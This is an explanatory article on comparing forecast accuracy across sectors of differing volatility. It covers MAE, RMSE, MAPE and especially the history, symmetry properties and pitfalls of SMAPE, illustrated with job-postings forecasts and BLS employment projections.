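# Comparing forecast accuracy across sectors of different volatility: SMAPE, scaled errors and rank correlation

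## Why errors from different sectors are hard to compare

Forecast accuracy is how close predicted values are to the values that later occur. Companies, governments and researchers measure it to choose between forecasting methods and to decide how much to rely on a prediction. They often forecast many series at once, such as employment in each industry, sales of each product group or house prices in each region. A sector here is any category with its own series. Sectors differ in size and volatility, so their forecast errors can differ in size for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's skill.

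Job advertisements are a good example. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict labour demand in 55 US occupational sectors, including software development, construction and education. The data come from Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker*, which measures each sector's postings on the job site Indeed relative to their level on 1 February 2020, so a reading of 101 means 1% more postings than on that day. The models received data for the 16 quarters from 2020 to 2023 and had to predict the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025. Some prompts asked for the numbers directly, some asked for multipliers to apply to the previous value, and some told the model to list events that might affect hiring before it gave any numbers. The baseline was a moving average, which predicts every future value as the mean of the last three observations.

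On the quarterly data, the moving average was more accurate, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) of 526, against 1,206 for the best language-model set-up, GPT-4o-mini with the direct prompt. The square roots of these errors are roughly 23 and 35 index points. On yearly values the order reversed, with 1,525 for the moving average and 656 for GPT-4o-mini with the multiplier prompt.

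Osborn and colleagues add that performance varied significantly across sectors, but their tables give average and median squared errors and no figure for any single sector. They also name the mean absolute error as a measure but do not tabulate it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the models failed in a few erratic sectors or almost everywhere. Even a full list of 55 errors would be hard to interpret by itself, because a large error can come from a poor forecast, a big sector or an unpredictable one.

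### Terms

The actual, A, is the value that occurred, and the forecast, F, is the value someone predicted for it. The error is the difference between the two. The textbook chapter *Error measures* defines it as F − A, while *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines it as A − F. The sign matters only for判断 whether forecasts run too high or too low on average, and the measures below do not depend on it.

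*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point. The horizon is the distance from there to the predicted period. The test period is the time over which an evaluator compares forecasts with actuals, and the forecasting method must not use data from it. In the quarterly job-postings test, the origin is the end of 2023, the horizon runs from one quarter to eight, and the test period is 2024–2025.

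Volatility is how much a series varies unpredictably from period to period, relative to its level. Predictable seasonal swings, such as shops advertising more jobs every autumn, don't add to a sector's volatility, and Indeed Hiring Lab removes them from each sector separately. The level matters because a surprise of 10,000 postings is 1% of a sector with a million postings but half of one with 20,000. A common measure of volatility is the log-volatility, σ, the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of the logarithm of the series. A σ of 0.05 corresponds to surprises of around 5% in a typical period.

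### Three measures on two invented sectors

With n forecasts in the test period, the three most familiar measures are:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |A − F|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (A − F)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |A − F| / |A|

Suppose a large, steady sector has about a million postings a quarter and a small, volatile one has about 20,000. The forecaster predicts 1 million for the large sector and 20,000 for the small one every quarter.

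| Quarter | Steady: actual (thousands) | Absolute error | As % of actual | Volatile: actual (thousands) | Absolute error | As % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 20 | 2.0% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,030 | 30 | 2.9% | 32 | 12 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 990 | 10 | 1.0% | 16 | 4 | 25% |

For the steady sector, MAE is (20 + 10 + 30 + 10)/4 = 17.5 thousand postings, RMSE is √[(400 + 100 + 900 + 100)/4] = 19.4 thousand, and MAPE is 1.7%. For the volatile sector, MAE is (10 + 5 + 12 + 4)/4 = 7.75 thousand, RMSE is √[(100 + 25 + 144 + 16)/4] = 8.4 thousand, and MAPE is 45.6%. The steady sector's forecasts are worse by a factor of more than two on MAE and RMSE, but better by a factor of 26 on MAPE.

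MAE gives this result because it is in the units of the data. If every actual and every forecast in a sector is multiplied by ten, its MAE and RMSE also grow tenfold, though the forecasts are no worse. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 units on average and dismal for one that sells 30. Either measure can compare two methods on the same series, but in an average or ranking across sectors, large series outweigh small ones. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe a case from the M-competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. Arnold Zellner had declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because its RMSE was lowest. Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

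Squaring the errors makes comparison harder because it gives the largest errors most of the weight. In the quarterly job-postings test, GPT-4o-mini with the multiplier prompt had a median squared error of about 1,600 and a mean of about 2 × 10²⁹. A few runaway forecasts can produce a mean that large, so it is no guide to the typical forecast.

An index such as Indeed's, which sets every sector to 100 on the same date, removes the effect of a sector's number of postings but not of its volatility. If the forecasts in the invented example are set to 100, the steady sector's MAE is 1.75 points and the volatile sector's is 38.75. An average of squared errors over Indeed's 55 sectors will therefore depend mostly on the sectors that moved furthest from their forecasts, even if those sectors have few postings.

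MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by its own actual value. This makes percentages from different sectors look comparable, and they roughly are for two steady sectors of different size. But the penalty depends on whether the forecast or the actual is larger. An actual of 10 with a forecast of 20 counts as a 100% error, while an actual of 20 with a forecast of 10 counts as 50%. As Armstrong and Collopy point out, the error for a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% (as long as the forecast is not negative), while the error for one that is too high has no upper limit.

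Small actual values can also make MAPE very large. If the volatile sector had received 1 thousand postings in the first quarter instead of 10 thousand, the error would have risen from 10 thousand to 19 thousand, and the sector's MAPE from 45.6% to 496%. With no postings, MAPE is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Some software skips quarters with zero postings, which *Error measures* rightly criticises. In the example, skipping the first quarter would lower MAPE from 45.6% to 27.5%, even though the error in that quarter would have doubled from 10 thousand to 20 thousand.

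Zeros are common in real data. Hyndman and Koehler show infinite percentage errors on Disney's monthly stock returns and on the monthly sales of a lubricant, and they regard neither series as unusual. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) is a simulation study that compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods. One of its simulated processes is intermittent, meaning that many periods have no demand, and MAPE could not be computed for any of those series.

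Even when the data contain no zeros, MAPE makes sense only for quantities with a meaningful zero, such as jobs or sales, as Armstrong and Collopy note. Indeed Hiring Lab used to publish job postings as percentage changes since February 2020, so the baseline was 0. It then re-released the series as an index with a baseline of 100, which adds 100 to every value. If a sector ended 5% above the baseline and the forecast was 10% above, the actual index value is 105, the forecast is 110, and the percentage error is 4.8%. On the older scale the values are 5 and 10, and the error is 100%. MAE and RMSE are the same on both scales. Anyone who reports a MAPE for such data has to state which scale they used.

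One popular alternative to MAPE is its symmetric version, SMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and the forecast and cannot exceed 200%. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recommends it for comparisons across series of different magnitude. Another alternative is weighted MAPE, which divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all actuals. For the two invented sectors together, the weighted MAPE is 2.5%, while the plain average of their two MAPEs is 23.7%. The weighted figure is close to the steady sector's own MAPE, and the plain average is not close to either sector's.

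### Four questions and one table

People use a table of errors by sector to answer at least four questions: which method is best, which sector is hardest to forecast, where the method improves on a simple rule, and whether the forecast ranks the sectors correctly, say from fastest-growing to slowest. These questions need different measures, and an official table of employment projections shows how much the answers can differ.

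The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that publishes employment figures, projects employment ten years ahead and later checks the projections. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* covers 16 major sectors from 2014 to 2024. It compares the projections with a straight line fitted to the previous ten years of employment, according to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. BLS calls this line a naïve model, but in most forecasting work, including that of Hewamalage and colleagues, a naive forecast repeats the last observed value. Five of the 16 sectors are enough to show the pattern. The column of misses in jobs gives the difference between actual and projected employment.

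| Sector | Actual 2024 (thousands) | BLS projection (thousands) | Miss (thousands) | BLS error | Trend-line error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 586 | 924 | 338 | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 6,655 | 4,777 | 1,878 | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Federal government | 3,000 | 2,346 | 654 | 21.8% | 3.1% |
| Health care and social assistance | 22,527 | 21,852 | 675 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Wholesale trade | 6,145 | 6,151 | 6 | 0.1% | 9.9% |

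The BLS projection was more accurate than the trend line. It had the smaller error in 12 of the 16 sectors, and its average percentage error was 12.1%, against 20.3% for the line. But mining, which has only 0.4% of the jobs, accounts for 30% of the sum of the BLS percentage errors. When methods are closer in accuracy, the choice of measure can change which one ranks first. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on 18 annual series by six different error measures. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 90 series the average rose to 0.68, so small-sample noise explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

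Which sector was hardest to forecast depends on the unit. Mining had the largest percentage error, but transportation and warehousing had the largest error in jobs, and mining ranked eleventh. The health care forecast was off by only 3.0%, but that was twice as many jobs as the error for mining. One test period is also weak evidence of how hard a sector is to forecast in the long run. BLS's *Industry Projections* gives errors in the projected annual growth rate for four earlier decades. Mining's error was 5.79 percentage points for 2002–12 and 5.74 for 2004–14, but 0.14 for 2006–16, the fifth smallest of the 16 sectors.

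Comparing a forecast with a trend line helps to separate a difficult sector from a bad forecast. In mining, both the line and the BLS projection missed badly, which suggests that the sector was hard to predict, but the BLS error was still more than a third smaller than the line's. In federal employment, the line missed by 3.1% and BLS by 21.8%, so most of the BLS error there came from the projection rather than the difficulty of the sector. In health care, both were close to the actual figure and to each other. The BLS percentage error alone would make that projection look like a success, although it hardly improved on the trend line.

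A forecast can also have large errors and still rank the sectors well. BLS expected total employment to grow by 0.6% a year, but it grew by 1.3%, and 12 of the 16 sector projections were too low. Underestimating every sector's growth rate by the same amount would add to the errors without changing the order of the sectors. Conversely, when sectors grow at nearly the same rate, even tiny errors can put them in the wrong order.

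A forecast can also rank outcomes well and still be little better than a simple rule. Maxim Massenkoff collected decades of predictions from the *Occupational Outlook*, the official US guide to careers. According to the summary of his study in Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), the occupations with strong growth forecasts did outgrow, by a significant margin, those for which the guide expected slow growth or decline. But the guide's forecasts were not much better than ones based only on each occupation's growth over the previous decade.

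## How SMAPE is calculated, and in what sense it is symmetric

SMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and the forecast, and then takes the mean over all n forecasts:

SMAPE = (100%/n) Σ |A − F| / [(|A| + |F|)/2]

Many authors instead write each term as 2|A − F| / (|A| + |F|), which gives the same number. The small, volatile sector from the invented example, with a forecast of 20 thousand postings every quarter, illustrates the calculation.

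| Quarter | Actual (thousands) | Forecast (thousands) | Absolute error | Average of actual and forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 26 | 46.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 18 | 22.2% |

The mean of the last column is the volatile sector's SMAPE, 39.3%, compared with a MAPE of 45.6%. For the steady sector both measures are 1.7%. Dividing by the level removes the difference in size between the sectors, but the volatile sector's SMAPE is still more than 20 times the steady sector's. SMAPE and MAPE differ most when an actual is very small. If the first quarter had only 1 thousand postings, the volatile sector's MAPE would be 496% but its SMAPE would be 67.9%, because SMAPE's denominator also includes the forecast of 20 thousand.

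### Where the formula came from

Rob Hyndman traces the formula's history in his blog post *Errors on percentage errors*. J. Scott Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985 because MAPE is biased towards low forecasts, whose percentage error cannot exceed 100%. His version divides the absolute error by (A + F)/2, without absolute values in the denominator. He gave its range as 0 to 200%, which is correct only if the data and forecasts are never negative. In 1986, Flores published a version exactly half as large. Armstrong did not mention the adjusted MAPE in his own 1992 comparison of error measures, written with Collopy.

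Makridakis (1993), in *Accuracy measures*, proposed almost the same formula, called it the symmetric MAPE and did not credit Armstrong. Makridakis had a slightly different objection to MAPE, which was that exchanging the actual and the forecast changes the error. With the numbers 100 and 150, MAPE is 33% if the actual is 150 and 50% if the actual is 100, while SMAPE is 40% in both cases.

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon then used SMAPE in M3, the third M-competition, and published the results in 2000. M3 covered 3,003 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. A simple method called Theta had the best SMAPE, and many later papers used it as a benchmark. The M3 paper defined SMAPE without absolute values in the denominator. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that all the M3 series were positive, but Hyndman points out on Hyndsight that some of the forecasts were negative,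 so the choice of definition affects the results. He could not reproduce the published M3 figures with any definition, which makes a newly calculated SMAPE hard to compare with them. The forecasts are public, so a researcher can recalculate every method's score with one formula.

The version with separate absolute values, |A| + |F|, appeared in an unpublished working paper by Chen and Yang in 2004. The M4 competition of 2018 used this version on 100,000 series (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*). The organisers ranked entries by an overall weighted average combining SMAPE with MASE, a scaled error, and also displayed both components (University of Nicosia, *M4 competition*).

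New versions of SMAPE keep appearing. In 2025 the forecasting journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on the measure, in which Slawek Smyl proposed a variant for series with many zeros and *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) retold its history.

### One forecast, several scores

The table below gives the scores of two forecasts, each taken alone, under five versions of the formula. The first forecast is 150 when the actual value is 100. The second is −10 when the actual value is 5, as might happen with growth rates.

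| Version | What divides the absolute error | Actual 100, forecast 150 | Actual 5, forecast −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1985, M3 | Average of A and F | 40% | −600% |
| Flores 1986 | Sum of A and F | 20% | −300% |
| Makridakis 1993 | Average of A and F, minus sign dropped | 40% | 600% |
| Chen and Yang 2004, M4 | Average of A and F, each without its sign | 40% | 200% |
| The same on a 0–100% scale | Sum of A and F, each without its sign | 20% | 100% |

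For positive numbers, the versions of SMAPE differ only by a factor of two. A SMAPE of 12% on the scale that ends at 100% is 24% on the scale that ends at 200%, so a figure reported without its scale is ambiguous. For negative numbers, the versions can give very different results. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that it is absurd for an "absolute" error to be negative, as SMAPE can be.

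The name attached to a SMAPE formula doesn't reliably identify the version either. The *SMAPE* documentation page for permetrics, a Python library of accuracy measures, attributes the formula with separate absolute values to Armstrong and the 0–100% scale to Makridakis. According to Hyndman, Armstrong used no absolute values and Makridakis's formula included the factor of 2. *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) still uses |A + F|, as Makridakis did in 1993.

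Another variant sets a minimum for the denominator, because small values make SMAPE unstable. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) replaces the denominator with the larger of |A| + |F| + ε and 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small constant. Taken literally, this formula also drops the division by two, so a forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 would score about 20%.

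When the actual and the forecast are both zero, the SMAPE term is 0/0, which is undefined. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual remedies: leave the term out, give it a special value, or add a small constant to the denominator. The permetrics library counts the term as zero. Suppose a sector has two quarters, one with a correct forecast of no postings and one with a term of 40%. SMAPE is 20% if the first quarter counts as zero and 40% if it is left out. Counting it as zero is more sensible, since the forecast was exactly right.

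### What is symmetric and what is not

The next table fixes the actual at 100 and varies the forecast. The last column is the absolute log error, |ln(F/A)|, written as a percentage.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error (as in MAPE) | SMAPE score | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 163.6% | 230.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.53% | 10.54% |
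| 110 | 10 | 10% | 9.52% | 9.53% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900% | 163.6% | 230.3% |

SMAPE is symmetric in ratios, meaning that forecasts too high and too low by the same factor get the same score. For example, a forecast of half the actual value scores the same as one of double. Swapping the actual and the forecast also leaves SMAPE unchanged, because the formula treats them identically.

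It is not symmetric for equal absolute errors. Forecasts of 50 and 150 both miss by 50, but the low one scores 66.7% and the high one 40%. MAPE gives both 50%. Castle and colleagues show the general case with an actual of μ and forecasts of μ + δ and μ − δ, where δ is positive and smaller than μ:

- too high by δ: 2δ / (2μ + δ)
- too low by δ: 2δ / (2μ − δ)

The low forecast has the smaller denominator, so it always scores worse. The ratio of its score to the high forecast's is (2μ + δ)/(2μ − δ), which is 1.11 for a 10% miss, 1.67 for a 50% miss, and approaches 3 as the miss approaches 100%. The difference between the scores is roughly (δ/μ)² when the miss is small, or one percentage point for a 10% miss and a hundredth of a point for a 1% miss. The asymmetry therefore hardly matters in a steady sector, but it can be large in a volatile one.

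Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, reached the same conclusion, calling the measure "far from symmetric", particularly for large errors. They also showed that SMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. For example, if the actual value is 100, a forecast of 40 misses by 60 and scores 85.7%, while a forecast of 200 misses by 100 and scores 66.7%.

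SMAPE removes two asymmetries of MAPE but introduces another. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, interpret Armstrong's complaint as a demand that the worst possible low forecast, zero, should score as badly as the worst possible high one, which is infinite. SMAPE satisfies this, since a forecast of zero scores 200% and the score approaches 200% as the forecast grows. It also removes Makridakis's discrepancy between 33% and 50%. But when the actual is 100, SMAPE scores forecasts of 90 and 110 differently, while MAPE scores them equally.

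Hewamalage and colleagues call SMAPE "arguably even less symmetric" than MAPE, but they use two different tests of symmetry. They fault percentage errors because exchanging A and F changes the result. SMAPE passes that test, but it fails Goodwin and Lawton's equal-error test, which MAPE passes. Hyndman argues on Hyndsight that the debate is of little use because the right kind of symmetry depends on the problem. That is fair as long as the person choosing the measure knows which kind of symmetry it has.

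### SMAPE as a compressed log error

A short derivation explains all the entries in the SMAPE column above. Suppose A and F are both positive, and let r = ln(F/A), so that F = A·eʳ. Putting this into one term of the formula cancels A:

2|F − A| / (F + A) = 2|eʳ − 1| / (eʳ + 1)

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(−r/2) gives

2|e^(r/2) − e^(−r/2)| / (e^(r/2) + e^(−r/2)) = 2·tanh(|r|/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, defined as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). It is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The score for a single forecast depends only on the ratio F/A. Exchanging A and F turns r into −r, but the score stays the same because of the absolute value.

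For a small log error r, the SMAPE term 2·tanh(|r|/2) is approximately |r| − |r|³/12. At a log error of 10%, the cubic term is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In a steady sector, SMAPE is therefore practically the mean absolute log error, on the same scale as the log-volatility σ. A forecast of double the actual has a SMAPE of 66.7% and a log error of 69.3%. The gap grows quickly for larger errors. A forecast ten times the actual has a SMAPE of 163.6% and a log error of 230%, while a forecast one hundred times the actual has a SMAPE of 196.0% and a log error of 461%.

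Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, recommends directly using the log of the ratio of prediction to actual, which requires both to be positive. In simulations where errors grew in proportion to the level of the data, this measure was far better than MAPE at selecting models. It has the same symmetry in ratios as SMAPE but no ceiling, so the penalty keeps growing as a forecast gets worse.

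### Which direction scores worse

Published descriptions of SMAPE differ on whether it is symmetric. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a literature review, says it treats forecasts that are too high and too low equally. Terven and colleagues write that overestimates and underestimates "of the same magnitude" contribute identical errors. The permetrics page has a warning that every variant penalises high forecasts more heavily. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) and Chen and colleagues say that SMAPE penalises low forecasts more heavily.

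In their discussion of MAPE, Terven and colleagues use an actual value of 100 and predictions of 50 and 150. Their SMAPE formula gives 66.7% for 50 and 40% for 150, so, contrary to their claim, misses of the same magnitude do not contribute the same error. This also affects their recommendation of SMAPE for tasks such as energy forecasting and stock control when predicting too much is about as costly as predicting too little. If each unit of error costs the same in both directions, MAE measures that cost, while SMAPE gives the low forecast in this example an error two thirds larger than that of the high forecast.

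The same figures contradict the permetrics warning when the actual is fixed, which is how people usually pose the question. The warning is correct when the forecast is fixed and the actual varies. With a forecast of 100, SMAPE is 66.7% for an actual of 50 and 40% for an actual of 150, so the forecast that is too high scores worse. In the volatile sector, the forecast of 20 thousand was 10 thousand too high in the first quarter and scored 66.7%, while in the third quarter it was 12 thousand too low and scored only 46.2%. Whether the actual or the forecast is fixed, the same absolute error gives a higher score when the sum of A and F is smaller.

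Sign conventions probably add to the confusion. If the error is A − F, a positive error means the forecast was too low, although many readers would expect the opposite. On Hyndsight, Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry wrong in their 2006 paper, and he suspects the sign convention was the cause. Writing "forecast above the actual" is safer than writing "positive error".

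### The case for the measure

Like MAPE, SMAPE has no units, so multiplying every actual and forecast by the same number does not change it, though Castle and colleagues note that a change in the mean does. The INSEAD working paper *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures* surveys the major measures and prefers symmetric MAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a specific method. By contrast, Hyndman sees little point in using SMAPE except for comparison with M3, and Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, calls it "either unnecessary or dangerous".

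SMAPE's other main attraction is that it caps the error for each forecast, so one extreme error cannot dominate the average the way one dominated the mean squared error in the job-postings test. Chen and colleagues count this resistance to outliers as an advantage.

The ceiling also hides bad failures. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* gives an example in which both actual values are 1 and the forecasts are 10 and 1. SMAPE is 81.8%, while the normalised root mean squared error is 636%. If the wrong forecast were 0.1, SMAPE would still be 81.8%, but the normalised error would fall to 64%. Whether a forecast ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low depends on what the forecast is for, and a company using it to decide how many people to hire would probably not consider them equally bad.

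Dividing by the larger of A and F would also give a unit-free, bounded measure, so those properties do not explain why the denominator should be the average. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, derive the average from relative error, for non-negative values. Because a measured value is itself only an approximation, they treat both the measurement and the forecast as estimates of an unknown true value v. An estimate has relative accuracy ε if it lies between v(1 − ε) and v(1 + ε). They define the distance between measurement and forecast as the smallest ε for which some v puts both within this range.

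If 100 and 150 both lie within a fraction ε of some value v, then 100 ≥ v(1 − ε) and 150 ≤ v(1 + ε). So v is at most 100/(1 − ε) and at least 150/(1 + ε). Such a v exists only if 150/(1 + ε) ≤ 100/(1 − ε), which rearranges to 50 ≤ 250ε. The smallest ε is therefore 20%, with v = 125, halfway between the two numbers. In general, the smallest ε is |A − F| / (A + F), which is half of SMAPE on the 200% scale.

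The derivation assumes that the actual and the forecast are equally prone to error. If the actual is exact, then v = A, and the smallest ε is |A − F| / A, the percentage error used in MAPE. Official counts of jobs or postings contain errors, but these are usually much smaller than the error of a forecast made years ahead. For such data, the derivation explains the formula for SMAPE but gives little reason to prefer it to MAPE.

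Kreinovich and colleagues also use the measure to explain why a geometric mean is often the best way to combine two forecasts. They conclude that √(xy) is the value with the smallest total distance to forecasts x and y, but this is wrong. For forecasts of 100 and 400, the geometric mean is 200, which on their scale is 33.3% from each, or 66.7% in total. The value 100 has distances of 0 and 60%, a smaller total. Their proof finds the point where the slope of the total distance is zero, but that point is the maximum between the two forecasts. This is because the curve in the tanh formula flattens as the log error grows, so one large log error adds less to the total than two half its size.

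## SMAPE for values near zero, growth rates and standardised data

The tanh formula holds only when the actual and the forecast are both positive. Job postings and sales usually meet that condition, but growth rates, temperatures and standardised data often do not, and SMAPE behaves very differently for them.

### Zeros and opposite signs

For an actual value A and a forecast F, a single SMAPE term is 2|A − F| / (|A| + |F|). If A is zero and F is not, the term becomes 2|F| / |F|, which is 200% however large the error is. The term is also 200% whenever A and F have opposite signs, because then |A − F| = |A| + |F|.

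If a sector has no postings in a quarter, a forecast of one posting gets a SMAPE of 200%, and so does a forecast of 50,000. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when the actual value is zero, a forecast can therefore get a good SMAPE only by being exactly zero, which gives forecasters of count data a reason to predict zero. If 60% of a sector's quarters have no postings and a method never predicts exactly zero, those quarters alone put its SMAPE at 120% or more.

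Some researchers nevertheless choose SMAPE because their data contain zeros. *Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of Monthly Rainfall in West Bengal* (2025), which forecasts rainfall by district, describes it as "well-behaved even in dry months". SMAPE stays finite in months without rain, while MAPE does not. But a forecast of 1 mm for a month without rain scores 200%, whereas a forecast of 100 mm for a monsoon month with 300 mm scores 100%, so the 1 mm miss counts twice as much as the 200 mm miss. The study also sets the term to zero when both values are zero, so a month without rain can score only 0% or 200%.

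Small errors can also produce large SMAPE scores when values are close to zero. If the actual value is 0.1, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0%, a forecast of 0.3 scores 100% and a forecast of −0.1 scores 200%. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* warns that SMAPE can become unstable when both the actual and the forecast approach zero.

### Levels and changes

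Economic forecasts are often about changes, such as next quarter's growth. The same forecast can have very different SMAPEs depending on whether the evaluator scores the growth rate or the level. In the table below, an index is at 100 before each forecast.

| Actual growth | Forecast growth | Miss (points) | SMAPE on growth | SMAPE on the index level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20% |
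| 0% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 200% | 0.20% |
| −0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 200% | 0.20% |
| 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.2 | 3.9% | 0.19% |
| 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 50% | 1.92% |

The first four forecasts have the same absolute error, but their SMAPE on growth rates ranges from 3.9% to 200%. The last forecast's absolute error is ten times the first's, but its SMAPE is half as large.

The choice between growth rates and levels also matters over long horizons. The BLS projected that total employment would grow 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2024, and it actually grew 1.3% a year. SMAPE is 74% on these growth rates but 6.9% on the employment levels they imply after ten years.

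Scoring the levels avoids the extreme values but can make even poor forecasts look accurate. If the index moves from 100 to 100.1, a forecast of no change scores 0.1% and a forecast of 100.3 scores 0.2%. Neither score shows whether the forecaster predicted the change better than a simple rule.

SMAPE distorts comparisons between sectors when it is applied to growth rates. Suppose one sector grows by 3% on average and another by 0.2%, and growth in each is equally often half a percentage point above and half a point below its average. If the forecaster always predicts the average, every forecast misses by half a point, but SMAPE is 17% for the fast-growing sector and 156% for the slow-growing one. Ranking sectors by SMAPE on growth rates therefore partly ranks them by how fast they grow.

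Monthly stock returns have the same problem. The Disney series in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* contains both zeros and negative values. Hewamalage and colleagues say they regularly find papers at leading machine-learning conferences that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, because the researchers assume it is a general-purpose error measure. Using SMAPE instead would replace the infinite or huge scores with many scores of 200%.

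### Where zero lies

SMAPE depends on where a scale puts zero. If the forecast is 20 degrees Celsius and the actual is 22, SMAPE is 9.5%. The same forecast and actual give 5.2% in Fahrenheit (68 and 71.6 degrees) and 0.7% in kelvin (293.15 and 295.15). The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* says that percentage errors make no sense in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Kelvin has a meaningful zero, but a SMAPE of 0.7% is hardly informative when all everyday temperatures lie between about 250 and 310 kelvin.

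Adding a constant c to every value changes the SMAPE term for an actual A and forecast F to 2|A − F| / (|A + c| + |F + c|). If the shifted actual and forecast have opposite signs, the score is 200%, and if c is very large, the score is close to zero. Unless the forecast is exactly right, an evaluator can obtain any score between these extremes by choosing c.

Shifting the zero point can also change which forecast has the lower SMAPE. With an actual value of 22, forecasts of 20 and 24 score 9.5% and 8.7%, so the higher forecast is slightly better. If the evaluator subtracts 30 from every value, the actual becomes −8 and the forecasts become −10 and −6. The scores are then 22.2% and 28.6%, so the lower forecast is better.

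Standardising a series moves its zero. The analyst subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts sectors of different size and volatility on a common scale. Researchers did this in a study of ten US industries, for example. The division does not affect SMAPE, because the standard deviation cancels, but the subtraction does, because zero now means "average" instead of "none". The denominator then measures how far the actual and forecast values are from the average, so SMAPE tends to be largest when a sector has an ordinary quarter.

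In their original units, the steady invented sector had a SMAPE of 1.7% and the volatile one 39.3%. Subtracting each sector's mean over the four quarters from its actuals and forecasts changes the scores to 173% and 180%. If an analyst instead subtracts a historical mean that happens to equal the forecast, every forecast becomes zero and both sectors score exactly 200%.

Analysts usually standardise a sector's values with a mean taken from past data, and the sector may since have moved away from that mean. When the actual is 3.0 standard deviations above the old mean and the forecast is 2.8 above it, SMAPE is 6.9%. When the actual is 0.1 above the old mean and the forecast is 0.1 below it, the error is still 0.2 standard deviations, but SMAPE is 200%. So a sector with a strong trend can score better than a stable one because its values are now far from the old mean.

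Standardising data before training is useful because most machine-learning models learn faster from values of similar size. It causes a problem only if researchers also score the forecasts on the standardised scale. SMAPE stays the same when forecasts and actual values are multiplied by the same constant, but changes when a constant is added to both. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026), which compares forecasting models under different preprocessing methods, calls SMAPE scale-independent, which is true only for multiplication. A SMAPE comparison between preprocessing methods is therefore fair only if every forecast is back in its original units. Dividing by the mean without subtracting it does not change SMAPE. Bandara, Hewamalage and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation*, prepare their series this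 way and then take logarithms. Logarithms move the zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so anyone scoring these forecasts with SMAPE has to convert them back first.

### What guesswork scores on data centred on zero

On data centred on zero, even a SMAPE of 120% can be better than guessing. A useful baseline is the expected score of a forecaster who knows only the typical spread of the series, modelled by drawing the forecast and the actual value independently from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero.

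Half the time the two have opposite signs, and the term is 200%. For the other half, treat the actual and the forecast as the coordinates of a point on a graph. Because the two draws are independent and have the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If θ is the angle between the horizontal axis and the line to the point, and both values are positive, the term is

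2|cos θ − sin θ| / (cos θ + sin θ) = 2|tan(45° − θ)|

Averaging this over all angles from 0° to 90° gives (4/π)·ln 2, or 88%. Two negative values give the same result. The expected SMAPE is therefore the average of 200% and 88%, which is 144%.

The result does not depend on the standard deviation, so the benchmark is the same for a steady sector and a volatile one. It depends only slightly on the shape of the distribution. It is 139% for values distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and 150% for the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

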